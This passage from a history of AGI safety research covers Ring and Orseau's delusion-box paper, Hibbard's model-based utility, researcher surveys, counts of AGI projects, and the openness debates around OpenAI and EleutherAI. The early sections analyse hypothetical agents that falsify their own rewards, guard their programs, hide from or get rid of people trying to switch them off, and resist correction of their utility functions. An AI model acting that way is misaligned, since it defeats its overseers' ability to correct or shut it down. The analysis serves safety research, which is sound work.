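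Mark Waser, another AGI researcher, argued in 2008 that intelligent systems tend towards ethical behaviour, so highly capable ones were less of a threat than Omohundro thought. Cooperation often benefits a system, but only while others have something to offer or can retaliate. This gives some support to the hope that many AIs would check one another, since AIs of similar strength would have reasons to trade rather than fight. However, each would still have a reason to gather what resources it could, and people might have little to offer any of them.

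### Ring and Orseau's delusion box

At the 2011 conference in Mountain View, California, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analyzed a different failure. An AI may find it easier to change what it sees than to change the world, and the paper worked out which kinds of AI would change what they see. Mark Ring worked at the Swiss institute where Hutter had defined AIXI, and Laurent Orseau worked at an agricultural research institute in Paris. The paper and a companion paper won a prize for AGI theory that year.

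Ring and Orseau's agents are variations on AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power that Yudkowsky and Goertzel had argued about. In the usual setting, the agent receives observations from the world unaltered. Ring and Orseau put a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. At each step the agent acts on the world and also gives the box a program, which can alter the next observation before the agent receives it. At first the box changes nothing. It represents any way for a machine to tamper with its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its rewards.

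Ring and Orseau considered four agents with different goals. One, a reinforcement-learning agent, receives a reward between 0 and 1 with each observation and acts to get as much reward as possible. Once it is confident that the box exists, it makes the box report a reward of 1 every time.

Suppose the agent assigns probability *p* to the box existing, and honest work would earn an average reward of *r* if it does. Using the box is worth more than *p*, because the agent gets full reward if the box is real. Honest work is worth less than *pr* + (1 − *p*), which assumes that the agent would get full reward if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). This bound is two thirds if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and about 91% if it earns 0.9. A higher reward for honest work delays the cheating, but an agent that explores enough can still become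 certain enough to use the box.

A goal-seeking agent tries to reach a particular goal, which it recognizes from its observations, and the value of success halves with each step of delay. It uses the box to produce the observations it would see if it had succeeded. If faking success takes one step and real success takes ten, it will do this once it puts the chance that the box exists above 1 in 512. A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it uses the box to produce monotonous observations.

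A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible explanations of the world as it can. The box is of little use for this because it can only send back what the agent programmed it to send. Ring and Orseau concluded that this agent, if it fully understood its situation, would not consistently use the box.

An agent that feeds itself false rewards may not be harmless. Ring and Orseau considered a case where the world can read and rewrite the agent's program. Once the reinforcement-learning agent has arranged to receive the maximum reward forever, its reward can fall only if someone changes the agent. Under some simplifying assumptions, it should then behave exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its own program intact. It can also keep watching for threats, because it needs to falsify only its reward.

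The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because the box replaces their view of the world, and they may need that view to survive. Ring and Orseau suggested that a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe before using the box, for instance by hiding, negotiating or getting rid of threats. People who tried to switch it off and repair it would be one such threat.

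A machine does not have to be superhuman to behave this way. If engineers reward a robot for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, hoping it will explore, it will soon learn to drive in circles. Ring and Orseau noted that even Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which searches for proofs, could use the delusion box. According to the Less Wrong entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find a way to control its own reward.

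Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for an AGI, since it was the only one of the four agents that behaved as its designers intended. That does not make it safe, because an agent that sought only knowledge would have no reason to spare people from its experiments, and by Omohundro's argument it would seek ever more equipment for them. Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems because they could not prove all of them.

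### Hibbard's model-based utility

Omohundro expected AIs to protect their measures of success, whereas Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent corrupts its measure as soon as it can. These results are compatible because the reinforcement-learning agent is built to maximize the score itself, while Omohundro's example is a chess robot meant to win games, which a false score would mislead.

Hibbard used this difference in a 2012 paper, "Model-based utility functions", in the AGI researchers' own journal. Ring and Orseau's agents calculate utility directly from their history of observations and actions. Hibbard proposed that an agent first use its history to work out a model of the world, then calculate utility from the state of the world in that model.

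A floor-cleaning robot whose utility depends on how clean the floor looks through its camera can raise that utility by taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. The photograph does not help if utility depends on how much dirt there is in the robot's model of the room, because the model includes the fact that the robot put the photograph there and so still contains the dirt. The robot also has a reason to leave the camera alone, because it will clean less well if it cannot see.

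The robot could instead interfere with the model, or with the rule for calculating utility. But it would judge that plan using its current model and rule, which predict a dirty floor. Hibbard argued that, under some common assumptions, such an agent would choose not to change its utility function even if it could. This helps if the designers chose the right function, but it also gives the agent a reason to resist correction if they chose the wrong one.

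The agent also needs an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol on a table for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. He thought that an agent with a bad model would have serious failures much simpler than wireheading, in which a machine tampers with its own reward. The term comes from experiments in which rats worked to receive electrical stimulation of their brains.

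A harder problem is that designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They must describe dirt well enough for the robot to recognize it in whatever model it builds. Hibbard accepted that this relies on assumptions that would not hold in every imaginable world, but he expected it to work for machines that people design for the physical world.

That seems reasonable when the goal concerns dirt. When the goal is human happiness, which Hibbard once wanted AIs to maximize, Yudkowsky's objection about tiny mannequins applies again, because an AI with a perfect model could know exactly how many mannequins it had made and count each as a success. Hibbard's proposal removes an AI's reason to deceive itself, but it does not stop an AI that has an accurate model of the world from pursuing the wrong goal.

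In another paper at the 2011 conference, Daniel Dewey dealt more directly with wrong goals. He suggested that an AI should be uncertain about its own utility function and learn about it from evidence. This resembled Yudkowsky's 2001 idea of treating stated goals as a best guess. Dewey's proposal left designers to decide what counts as evidence, which is difficult for much the same reason that describing a happy person is.

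### What people at the conferences expected

Few of the people who attended the conferences wrote papers like these. In March 2009, at the second conference, Goertzel, his father Ted and the risk researcher Seth Baum asked 21 attendees when they expected human-level AI and how it might turn out. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported that 11 were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others worked for research organizations or technology companies. All but four were doing AI research.

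The attendees gave dates for four milestones: passing a Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and exceeding human intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median estimates were a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. None of the attendees expected superhuman AI before the other milestones, but they disagreed about the order of those three. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine would have to hide its superior abilities to pass as human.

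The attendees were also asked what difference $100 billion a year in funding would make, although a typing error changed this to $1 billion on some questionnaires. Most expected it to bring the dates forward by only a few years. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) reported in *How long until human-level AI?* that attendees were particularly sceptical about spending the money on just a few approaches. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers.

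They were too cautious about the date and probably wrong about funding. In a 2025 experiment with five-minute conversations, judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they chose the real person. OpenAI achieved this by spending very heavily on one approach, which fits Hibbard's expectation that power would go to whoever could afford the machines.

Attendees estimated the chance that the first AI to pass a Turing test would be bad for humanity if it came from an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit company. Four put the chance above 60% in every case. Only four gave the same figure for all three developers, so most thought it mattered who built the AI first. But they disagreed about which developer would be worst, and especially about whether open-source projects were safer than the military. Some were more afraid of the AI itself, and others of the people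 who would control it.

In 2009, even AGI specialists did not agree that open source was safer, but the sample was very small and Goertzel was leading an open-source project. The Turing test also turned out to be a poor marker of danger. GPT-4.5 passed it without causing a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence about more capable systems.

Goertzel and the writer James Barrat sent two questions to people registered for the 2011 conference. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* gives the results from 60 replies, out of more than 200 registrations. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030, and about 85% thought it would benefit humanity. The second result is weak evidence that respondents saw little danger, because someone could expect AGI to be beneficial and still think there was a 20% chance of disaster.

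### Counting AGI projects

Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilization, later tried to find out what AGI projects were doing. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects. A larger search, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), found 72 projects in 37 countries.

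To find them, Fitzgerald and colleagues read the AGI journal and conference proceedings and searched Google, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted a project as active if it had posted a public update in the previous three years. They then read each project's website and publications and recorded, among other things, whether it published code, whether it had military ties and what it did about safety.

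Most of the apparent growth came from better searching. Using the new methods, Fitzgerald and colleagues found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017. They searched mainly in English and used only public information, so they could have missed projects, especially secret ones. Their count of 72 excludes another 39 supposed AGI projects that showed little sign of working on AGI.

The survey included OpenAI, DeepMind and groups inside other large companies, but 53 of the 72 projects had about 15 full-time staff or fewer. The largest were more than 100 times the size of the smallest. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded projects that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, unless they explicitly aimed at AGI. They warned that the picture would be substantially different if AGI came from such techniques, which most leading developers have since adopted.

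They counted projects because having more of them could increase the danger. In a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, teams race to build AGI first and can go faster by skimping on safety. The danger increases with the number of teams, and also when the teams are close in ability, because a small saving of time is then more likely to decide the winner. This complicates the claim that many AIs would keep one another safe, which depends on the AIs being roughly equal in strength, because in the model developers take more risks when they are closely matched.

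The projects in the survey varied greatly in size, which would make such a race less close but would also leave the small projects unable to check the large ones. Fitzgerald and colleagues were somewhat encouraged by how many projects shared staff, parent organizations or research, since people who already work together may find it easier to agree on safety standards.

### Safety in open and closed projects

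Fitzgerald and colleagues called a project active on safety if it had made dedicated efforts, and moderate if it only acknowledged the problem. Of the 72 projects, 18 were active, 12 were moderate and 4 dismissed the concerns. For the other 38 they found no clear position. Their descriptions of individual projects allow a comparison between those that published code and those that did not:

| | Published code | Gave code on request | Offered no code | All projects |
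|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on safety | 10 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| Acknowledged the problem | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Dismissed the concerns | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| No clear position | 14 | 2 | 22 | 38 |
| Total | 33 | 5 | 34 | 72 |

About 30% of the projects that published code were active on safety, compared with 15% of those that did not. Excluding OpenAI and the groups at Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu, Tencent and Uber narrows the gap to 8 of the 30 projects that published code and 5 of the 30 that did not. With so few projects, a difference this size could easily be due to chance. Open projects may also write more about themselves, which would make researchers more likely to find a statement about safety.

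The category of published code is also broad. A project qualified if it published any of its AGI code, so the category included DeepMind and OpenAI, even though neither let the public copy its most capable systems.

The safety ratings are even looser. DeepMind and OpenAI were rated active because they did long-term safety research together. Cyc, an old project to give computers common sense, was rated active because its system could explain its reasoning. The entry for OpenCog cites its developers' belief that an AGI could behave more ethically than any human, which is more a hope than a precaution. SingularityNET, which Goertzel also led, had no clear position, and neither did Hutter's AIXI project, although Ring and Orseau had based their safety research on AIXI.

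Loosemore's company Susaro also rated as active. On its website, the company promised AIs that were almost incapable of becoming unfriendly, while Loosemore dismissed a class of AI doomsday scenarios as incoherent. The promise is surprising because Loosemore had argued in 2006 that people could not work out in advance how a complex mind would behave.

The four dismissive projects had different reasons. Jeff Hawkins, whose company Numenta models the human neocortex, saw no threat to humanity from machine intelligence. Suzanne Gildert of Sanctuary AI, a robotics company, thought it was better to have more intelligence in the world. Eray Özkural, who led a project called Omega, considered the danger "comical". The Australian group Cerenaut worried about harm from AI, but thought organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were distracting people from the harm AI was already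 doing.

Baum found in 2017 that university projects were less likely than corporate ones to be active on safety. In 2020, 5 of the 13 purely academic projects at least acknowledged the problem, compared with 19 of the 42 purely corporate ones. The difference is small, and companies have more reason than universities to advertise their products as safe.

### Other safeguards

Several projects relied on the design of the system for safety, rather than on openness or a theory of friendliness. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit, wanted to model AGI on the human brain partly because it thought a mind similar to ours would be relatively safe. People might find such a mind easier to understand, but human minds are capable of deceit and cruelty. New Sapience, an American company, chose a design without randomness, which it considered more reliable. But even a program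 that is predictable in principle can do something its designers didn't foresee.

Others tried to protect themselves from commercial pressure. GoodAI in Prague had a safety team and said that building AGI was neither a race nor a way to make money, though it also wanted to build AGI as fast as possible. In Britain, a non-profit called Big Mother planned to build an AGI that all of humanity would own, and expected this to take 50 to 100 years, or longer if safety required it. Working that slowly makes a project less likely to make mistakes, but it doesn't slow down other projects.

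AERA, a project at Reykjavik University, refused military ties. Its leader, Kristinn Thórisson, criticized military AI, and the group also wrote about keeping an AI safe as it improved itself. Fitzgerald and colleagues could confirm that only one other project had no military connection, the Human Brain Project, whose European Union funding restricted it to civilian work. They found that nine projects had such connections, mostly through grants for basic research, and could not tell whether the other 61 did.

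A project that refuses military money may still help an army if it publishes its code, because the army can download it without asking. AERA had no code online. The Human Brain Project gave out code only on request and had expressed concern that armed forces might misuse open-source code. Five of the nine projects with military connections published their code.

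## OpenAI's founding argument for spreading AI widely, and its critics, 2015 to 2019

OpenAI, now one of the largest AI companies, began in December 2015 as a small non-profit with nine founding researchers and engineers. Its founders feared that Google, which had bought Legg's company DeepMind the year before, would build AGI first and keep control of it. Like Hibbard and Goertzel, they argued that people would be safer with many AIs under many people's control. They had far richer backers than earlier groups with this view. Within a month, they privately agreed that they would eventually publish less.

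Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, suggested the project to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, in an email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In June he proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for "individual empowerment", but that five people decide how to use it when the right use was not obvious. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires.

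### What the founders said in public

In its announcement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) described AI as "an extension of individual human wills" that should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015) reproduced the text the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks. In that copy, the sentence ends "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely", the word that made safety a limit on how far the founders would spread AI. In both versions, OpenAI says researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish", but doesn't promise to publish everything.

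Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Should AI Be Open?* Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, but said it would "just be open source and useable by everyone". When Levy asked whether this would help a Dr. Evil, Altman said he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor. He was also thinking of accidents, because nothing could counteract a single supremely powerful AI if it went "off the rails".

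Altman also told Levy that "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone". But three weeks before the launch, he had told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The precaution was sensible, but it meant the public would get the most powerful systems only if a few directors approved.

### Alexander's careless developer

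Alexander's reply, published on 17 December, opens with a parable in which people in 1920 fear that one country will monopolize atomic bombs. They discover how to make a bomb from the parts of a Model T car, although a small mistake in building it would blow up half the world. They send instructions to every household to prevent a monopoly, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about, because anyone who could make a superintelligence do what he wanted would already have solved the hardest problem. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves years, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good, giving that team a long enough lead to have time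 for testing.

Publishing the research removes that lead. Dr. Good may work out all the basic principles and wisely decide not to build anything yet, but if he has put them online, Dr. Amoral can download them, build the machine and switch it on. Openness therefore risks "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed" of AI research.

How bad this is depends on how quickly AI improves and how hard it is to control. Alexander discussed three of the four combinations below. He said little about a soft takeoff with AIs that are hard to control, so the entry for that case extends his reasoning.

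| | AIs are easy to control | AIs are hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Soft takeoff | Many groups have similar AIs, and openness stops any one of them from dominating | People can learn from failures in weak AIs, but careless groups may not wait for the lessons |
| Hard takeoff | Dr. Evil becomes a real danger, and publishing helps him | The least careful group's AI escapes control before anyone can respond |

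Alexander took a hard takeoff seriously partly because of evolution. By his account, it took about twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He suspected that once researchers had an AI as intelligent as a cow, they might reach superintelligence mostly by making it bigger. On control, he pointed out that after years of work by excellent engineers, Google Maps still occasionally directed drivers off cliffs. A superhuman AI might not let anyone fix its errors the way Google can fix a map.

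The evolutionary evidence is weak, because people went from spears to nuclear weapons mainly by accumulating and sharing knowledge, with brains much like those they started with. The speed of that change does not show that a slightly better mind would suddenly become a far better one. The "most careless person in the world" is also an exaggeration, because Dr. Amoral needs a supercomputer, but the argument requires only one careless group that can afford one.

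Alexander was least convincing about concentrated power. He expected governments to break up a company that became too strong, and wrote that a world run by Google's co-founder Larry Page was not comparable to extinction. Extinction is worse, but someone who thought a permanent dictatorship much more likely could accept his whole account of the race and still prefer openness.

### Replies from defenders of openness

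In March 2016, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave a more guarded version of the founding argument in answers he drafted for a fact-checker at *Wired*. He wrote that many agents with about the same abilities "could keep any one bad actor in check", but did not claim to have all the answers. His argument did not address a hard takeoff, in which the agents' abilities would not stay roughly equal.

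Other defenders answered Alexander more directly, arguing that if careless developers are going to race anyway, they should have the careful team's methods of control. Those methods may work only on the careful team's system, so the team might need to publish the system too. That would help with developers who skip safety work because it takes too long, since the work would already be done. It would not help with developers who would leave out the safeguards even if including them took no extra work. Defenders also argued that working in the open reassures a group's rivals that it does not plan to impose its values on them.

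Another argument was that having many AIs spreads the risk. As with the several teams that Legg wanted to back, having more AIs makes it more likely that at least one is good, but also that at least one is bad. Having many AIs is therefore safer if one good AI can protect everyone, and more dangerous if one bad AI can destroy everyone. Which of these holds depends on the offence–defence balance, and there was little evidence about that before the 2020s.

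Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, later rejected the comparison. In a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he said the short-term dangers of proprietary AI were considerably higher than "any imagined catastrophe" from the misuse of open-source systems. He feared that a few companies would control what everyone reads and watches. Both he and Alexander could be right, because LeCun was writing about systems that would arrive soon and Alexander was writing about superintelligence.

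Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, looked for a compromise in *Clopen AI* (2016). She argued that developers could share papers and data fairly safely, because other people would struggle to rebuild a system from them, but that releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be "extremely unsafe". A developer could instead publish the part of the code that defined the AI's objective and withhold the part that pursued it, so the public could check what the AI was for.

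This would expose a company that had told its AI to maximize profits. It would be less useful for detecting misalignment because a trained AI can end up with a different aim from the one its designers wrote down, as in Yudkowsky's example of smiles and smiley faces.

### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was the first detailed academic treatment of the question. He used "openness" mostly to mean releasing code promptly and publishing ideas and algorithms freely.

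He thought the short-term effects were good because more people could use existing techniques at almost no cost. In the longer term, requiring every company to share its discoveries might discourage some from doing research, because they could no longer profit from having an idea to themselves. But a single laboratory that chose to share would probably speed up progress, and he expected faster progress to be beneficial for the time being.

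Bostrom considered two problems with advanced AI. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good. He noted that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so anyone who cares mainly about people now alive has a reason to want advanced AI developed quickly, as Clemmensen had argued in 1996. But anyone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding extinction.

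Bostrom expected openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of progress, but he worried more about its effect on the race between developers. If they all have the same algorithms, they will finish closer together. A team with a working AI might need six more months to build and test its controls. With a year's lead, it could do this and still launch first. If openness has cut its lead to two months, it must either skip the work or let a less careful rival overtake it.

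The same applies to any safety measure that makes an AI less effective. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it without falling behind.

Openness also affects who wins the race, but Bostrom could not tell whom it would favour overall. If everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, which favours governments and rich companies. But published ideas also help small groups that could never have found all of them on their own. He illustrated this with a model in which AGI requires several key ideas and researchers find each one at random, though he admitted the model was too simple to be realistic.

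Suppose a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any given idea in time, so a team of ten has about a 65% chance. If AGI requires five ideas and nobody publishes, the team is nearly 12,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all. If other people have already published four of the five, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to find the last one. When ideas are scarce and computers are plentiful, openness could therefore help a small group take over, which is the outcome OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent.

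Bostrom also doubted that, in a world with many AIs, some would protect people from the others. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. Developers who use the same published code are also likely to build similar AIs with the same flaws. Competition among AIs might not serve people as competition among companies does, because companies operate under a state that enforces the law. Without a state strong enough to restrain the AIs, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to side with a powerful neighbour and hope it won.

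He was much more favourable to openness about safety. Developers get less feedback on whether an AI is safe than on whether it works, so they can fool themselves about safety more easily, which makes outside critics particularly useful. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, since everyone shares the benefit, while a developer gains most from making its own product more capable. Unlike published code, which mostly helps careless developers to go faster, published safety methods help them to be safer.

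Bostrom thought openness about an AI's capabilities would have mixed effects. It would give governments and the public time to prepare, but in the race model he had developed with Armstrong, teams took more risks when they knew how their rivals were doing. He thought openness about developers' goals and who controls them was generally good, because rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to rush.

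Safety research is hard to separate from other AI research. For example, training a chatbot on people's approval makes it better at following instructions and also makes it a much better product. Bostrom recognized this problem and called openness about safety "unambiguously good" only if it did not reveal too much else.

### "Start being less open"

OpenAI's founders discussed Alexander's essay on 2 January 2016, 22 days after the launch. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a correspondent sent Musk the essay and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Musk forwarded it to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director.

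Sutskever summarized the argument fairly and did not dispute it. He thought OpenAI should "start being less open" as AGI came nearer. He took the company's name to mean only that everyone would benefit from AI once it was built, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he considered sharing everything the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

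Bostrom noticed the same incentive. The best young researchers want to publish because it builds their reputations, so a lab that wants to hire them has a selfish reason to be open. That reason weakens once the lab can attract people in other ways.

The cost of computers soon made the original plan even harder to follow. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that a competitive laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. The founders began negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted control of it at first. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told him that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", although OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an AGI dictatorship. Musk ended the discussions the same day. The founders also considered selling digital tokens, as SingularityNET did, but the idea worried some of the safety team,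 and Musk thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free" by publishing its research without being able to compete. He argued that Google could copy any published advance almost immediately and run it on far more computers. His argument also casts doubt on Krakovna's view that papers are fairly safe to share, at least when the reader is a rich company with many skilled engineers.

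Musk left the board in February. In April Altman sent him a draft charter in which OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". Musk answered, "Sounds fine". In the draft, OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge which projects qualified.

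OpenAI had also changed its stated aim. In its 2015 announcement, it had promised to spread AI. On a mission page from when it had 60 staff, it instead promised to spread "AGI's benefits" as widely as possible, which it could do without letting anyone copy its systems. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, and in March it set up a company that could pay its first investors up to 100 times what they had put in. Altman explained in a draft announcement that OpenAI would need many billions of dollars and had been unable to raise that much as a non-profit.

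Bostrom had seen the weakness in a policy of being open while the danger is low and secretive later. It keeps most of the benefits of openness and avoids the worst risks, but nobody can rely on such a developer to share advanced AI, which was the main reason for wanting openness. OpenAI could not take back the code it had published, but nothing in the announcement obliged it to publish the next system. A binding promise would have needed someone outside OpenAI with the power to enforce it, and would have made it harder to withhold a dangerous model. Meta, once a champion of open models, later also withheld its most capable ones, citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*.

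OpenAI became more secretive before anyone could test whether many AIs would restrain a bad one, since no system it had built by 2019 was powerful enough to need restraining. No Dr. Amoral used OpenAI's early research to cause a catastrophe, either. Secrecy may also gain careful developers less time than Alexander hoped, since *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts open-weight models only a few months behind closed ones.

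Musk eventually sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning OpenAI into a money-making business behind his back. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the case concerned whether the founders' early messages had created a charitable trust, and that Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to such a trust. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims, so the verdict did not settle whether the founders' promises had ever bound OpenAI.

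## EleutherAI and the release of models for safety research, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, and researchers began to argue publicly about whether a developer should ever withhold a language model. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening with several paragraphs of plausible text. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the process, calls this a "staged release".

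OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 for spam, false news stories and fake accounts. It also wanted AI researchers to discuss what they should publish before they had anything more dangerous to withhold. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that most academic researchers who worked on language disliked the decision to withhold GPT-2. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity.

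The online magazine The Gradient published both sides. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, distinguished technologies that destroy, such as engineered viruses, from those that deceive, such as Photoshop. He argued that society has to restrict access to the destructive kind, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once everyone knows about it. Stalin could deceive people by erasing executed rivals from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered. In the sample OpenAI had chosen to showcase, about a newly discovered herd of unicorns, GPT-2 gave the animals four horns. Zhang also doubted that the model was good enough to deceive many people.

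Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried more about thousands of short, varied comments making an unpopular opinion look popular than about any single fake. Near-identical wording had made an earlier flood of fake comments to a US regulator easier to detect, and GPT-2 could vary the wording with no extra effort. He expected someone to reproduce the model within months, but thought that lawmakers and researchers could use the time before then.

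Zelikman had the better argument about deception, because knowing that fakes exist helps a reader doubt a single comment but does not tell them how many real people hold an opinion. Zhang was right about GPT-2 itself, since OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By 2024, anyone could train a similar model from scratch for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

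### Leahy's copy of GPT-2

On 6 June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own version of the full GPT-2 model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. His expenses were this low because Google had given him the main computing power for free. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone showed him "a convincing reason not to".

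A week later Leahy decided against it. He had talked for an hour with three OpenAI researchers, who told him more about the possible dangers, but it was Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who persuaded him. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, Leahy explained that the decision "isn't just about GPT2". He argued that someone would eventually create something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to be used to caution by then. If they ridiculed or overrode anyone who delayed a release, he warned, developers would compete to take the fewest precautions. He thought delaying a release for more evaluation "should be the norm rather than the exception".

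His copy was also much worse than he had believed. *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019) reports a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. GPT-2 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 9 equally likely words, and the copy as if it were choosing among 109. Leahy thought the copy was probably less dangerous than the smallest version OpenAI had already published, although it might save someone else some computing. A reader on Less Wrong called his decision purely symbolic. It largely was, but Leahy was trying to set a precedent, which is easiest to do when little is at stake.

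A precedent works only if others follow it, but two master's students with no experience of language modelling soon published their own copy of GPT-2, called *OpenGPT-2*. They argued that a great many people could do the same, and that these models were the best tools for detecting the text such models generate. When any one of many groups can publish something, the group most willing to do so decides for all of them, a problem Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. If ten groups each independently have a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten will is only about 35%.

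### A chat server builds its own models

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and let people use it only through its own service. That July, on a chat server for machine learning enthusiasts, Leahy jokingly suggested building a copy. According to EleutherAI's history of its first year, the reply was "this but unironically". Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao, who by their own account had nothing better to do at the height of the pandemic, started a separate server. They first called it LibreAI and then EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty.

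Anyone could join EleutherAI and read almost everything. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report in *EleutherAI* that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Someone with an idea would start a project and recruit volunteers from whoever was reading. This worked well for exciting tasks, but volunteers tended to abandon dull ones.

| Release | Date | Contents |
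|---|---|---|
| The Pile | January 2021 | About 800 gigabytes of text from 22 collections, for training language models |
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | Models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | A model with 6 billion parameters |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | A model with 20 billion parameters, then the largest of its kind that anyone could download |
| Pythia | 2023 | A family of models of different sizes, with copies saved throughout training |

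EleutherAI never matched GPT-3's size. VentureBeat reported in early 2021 that training a model that large would have taken more than two years, even with the chips Google provided for free. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computers, then lent its hardware in return for an open model that its customers could use. The resulting model could run on two high-end gaming graphics cards, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), but retraining it took far more hardware.

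EleutherAI had therefore done much more to decentralize the copying of models than the computing power needed to train them. Leahy accepted this with regret, telling VentureBeat that "whoever has the biggest computer will make the biggest model". Hibbard had made a similar argument in 2003.

### Why release a large language model?

In a 2021 post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI answered people who thought its project was dangerous. It wanted many people to be able to study the same AI, so that they would understand such systems before more dangerous ones arrived. Altman, by contrast, had hoped in 2015 that many AIs would restrain a bad one. EleutherAI's argument has three main premises.

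**Safety research needs access to large models.** People who use a company's service see only the model's answers, but interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, need its weights. EleutherAI added that some abilities appear only in larger models, so studying small ones is not enough.

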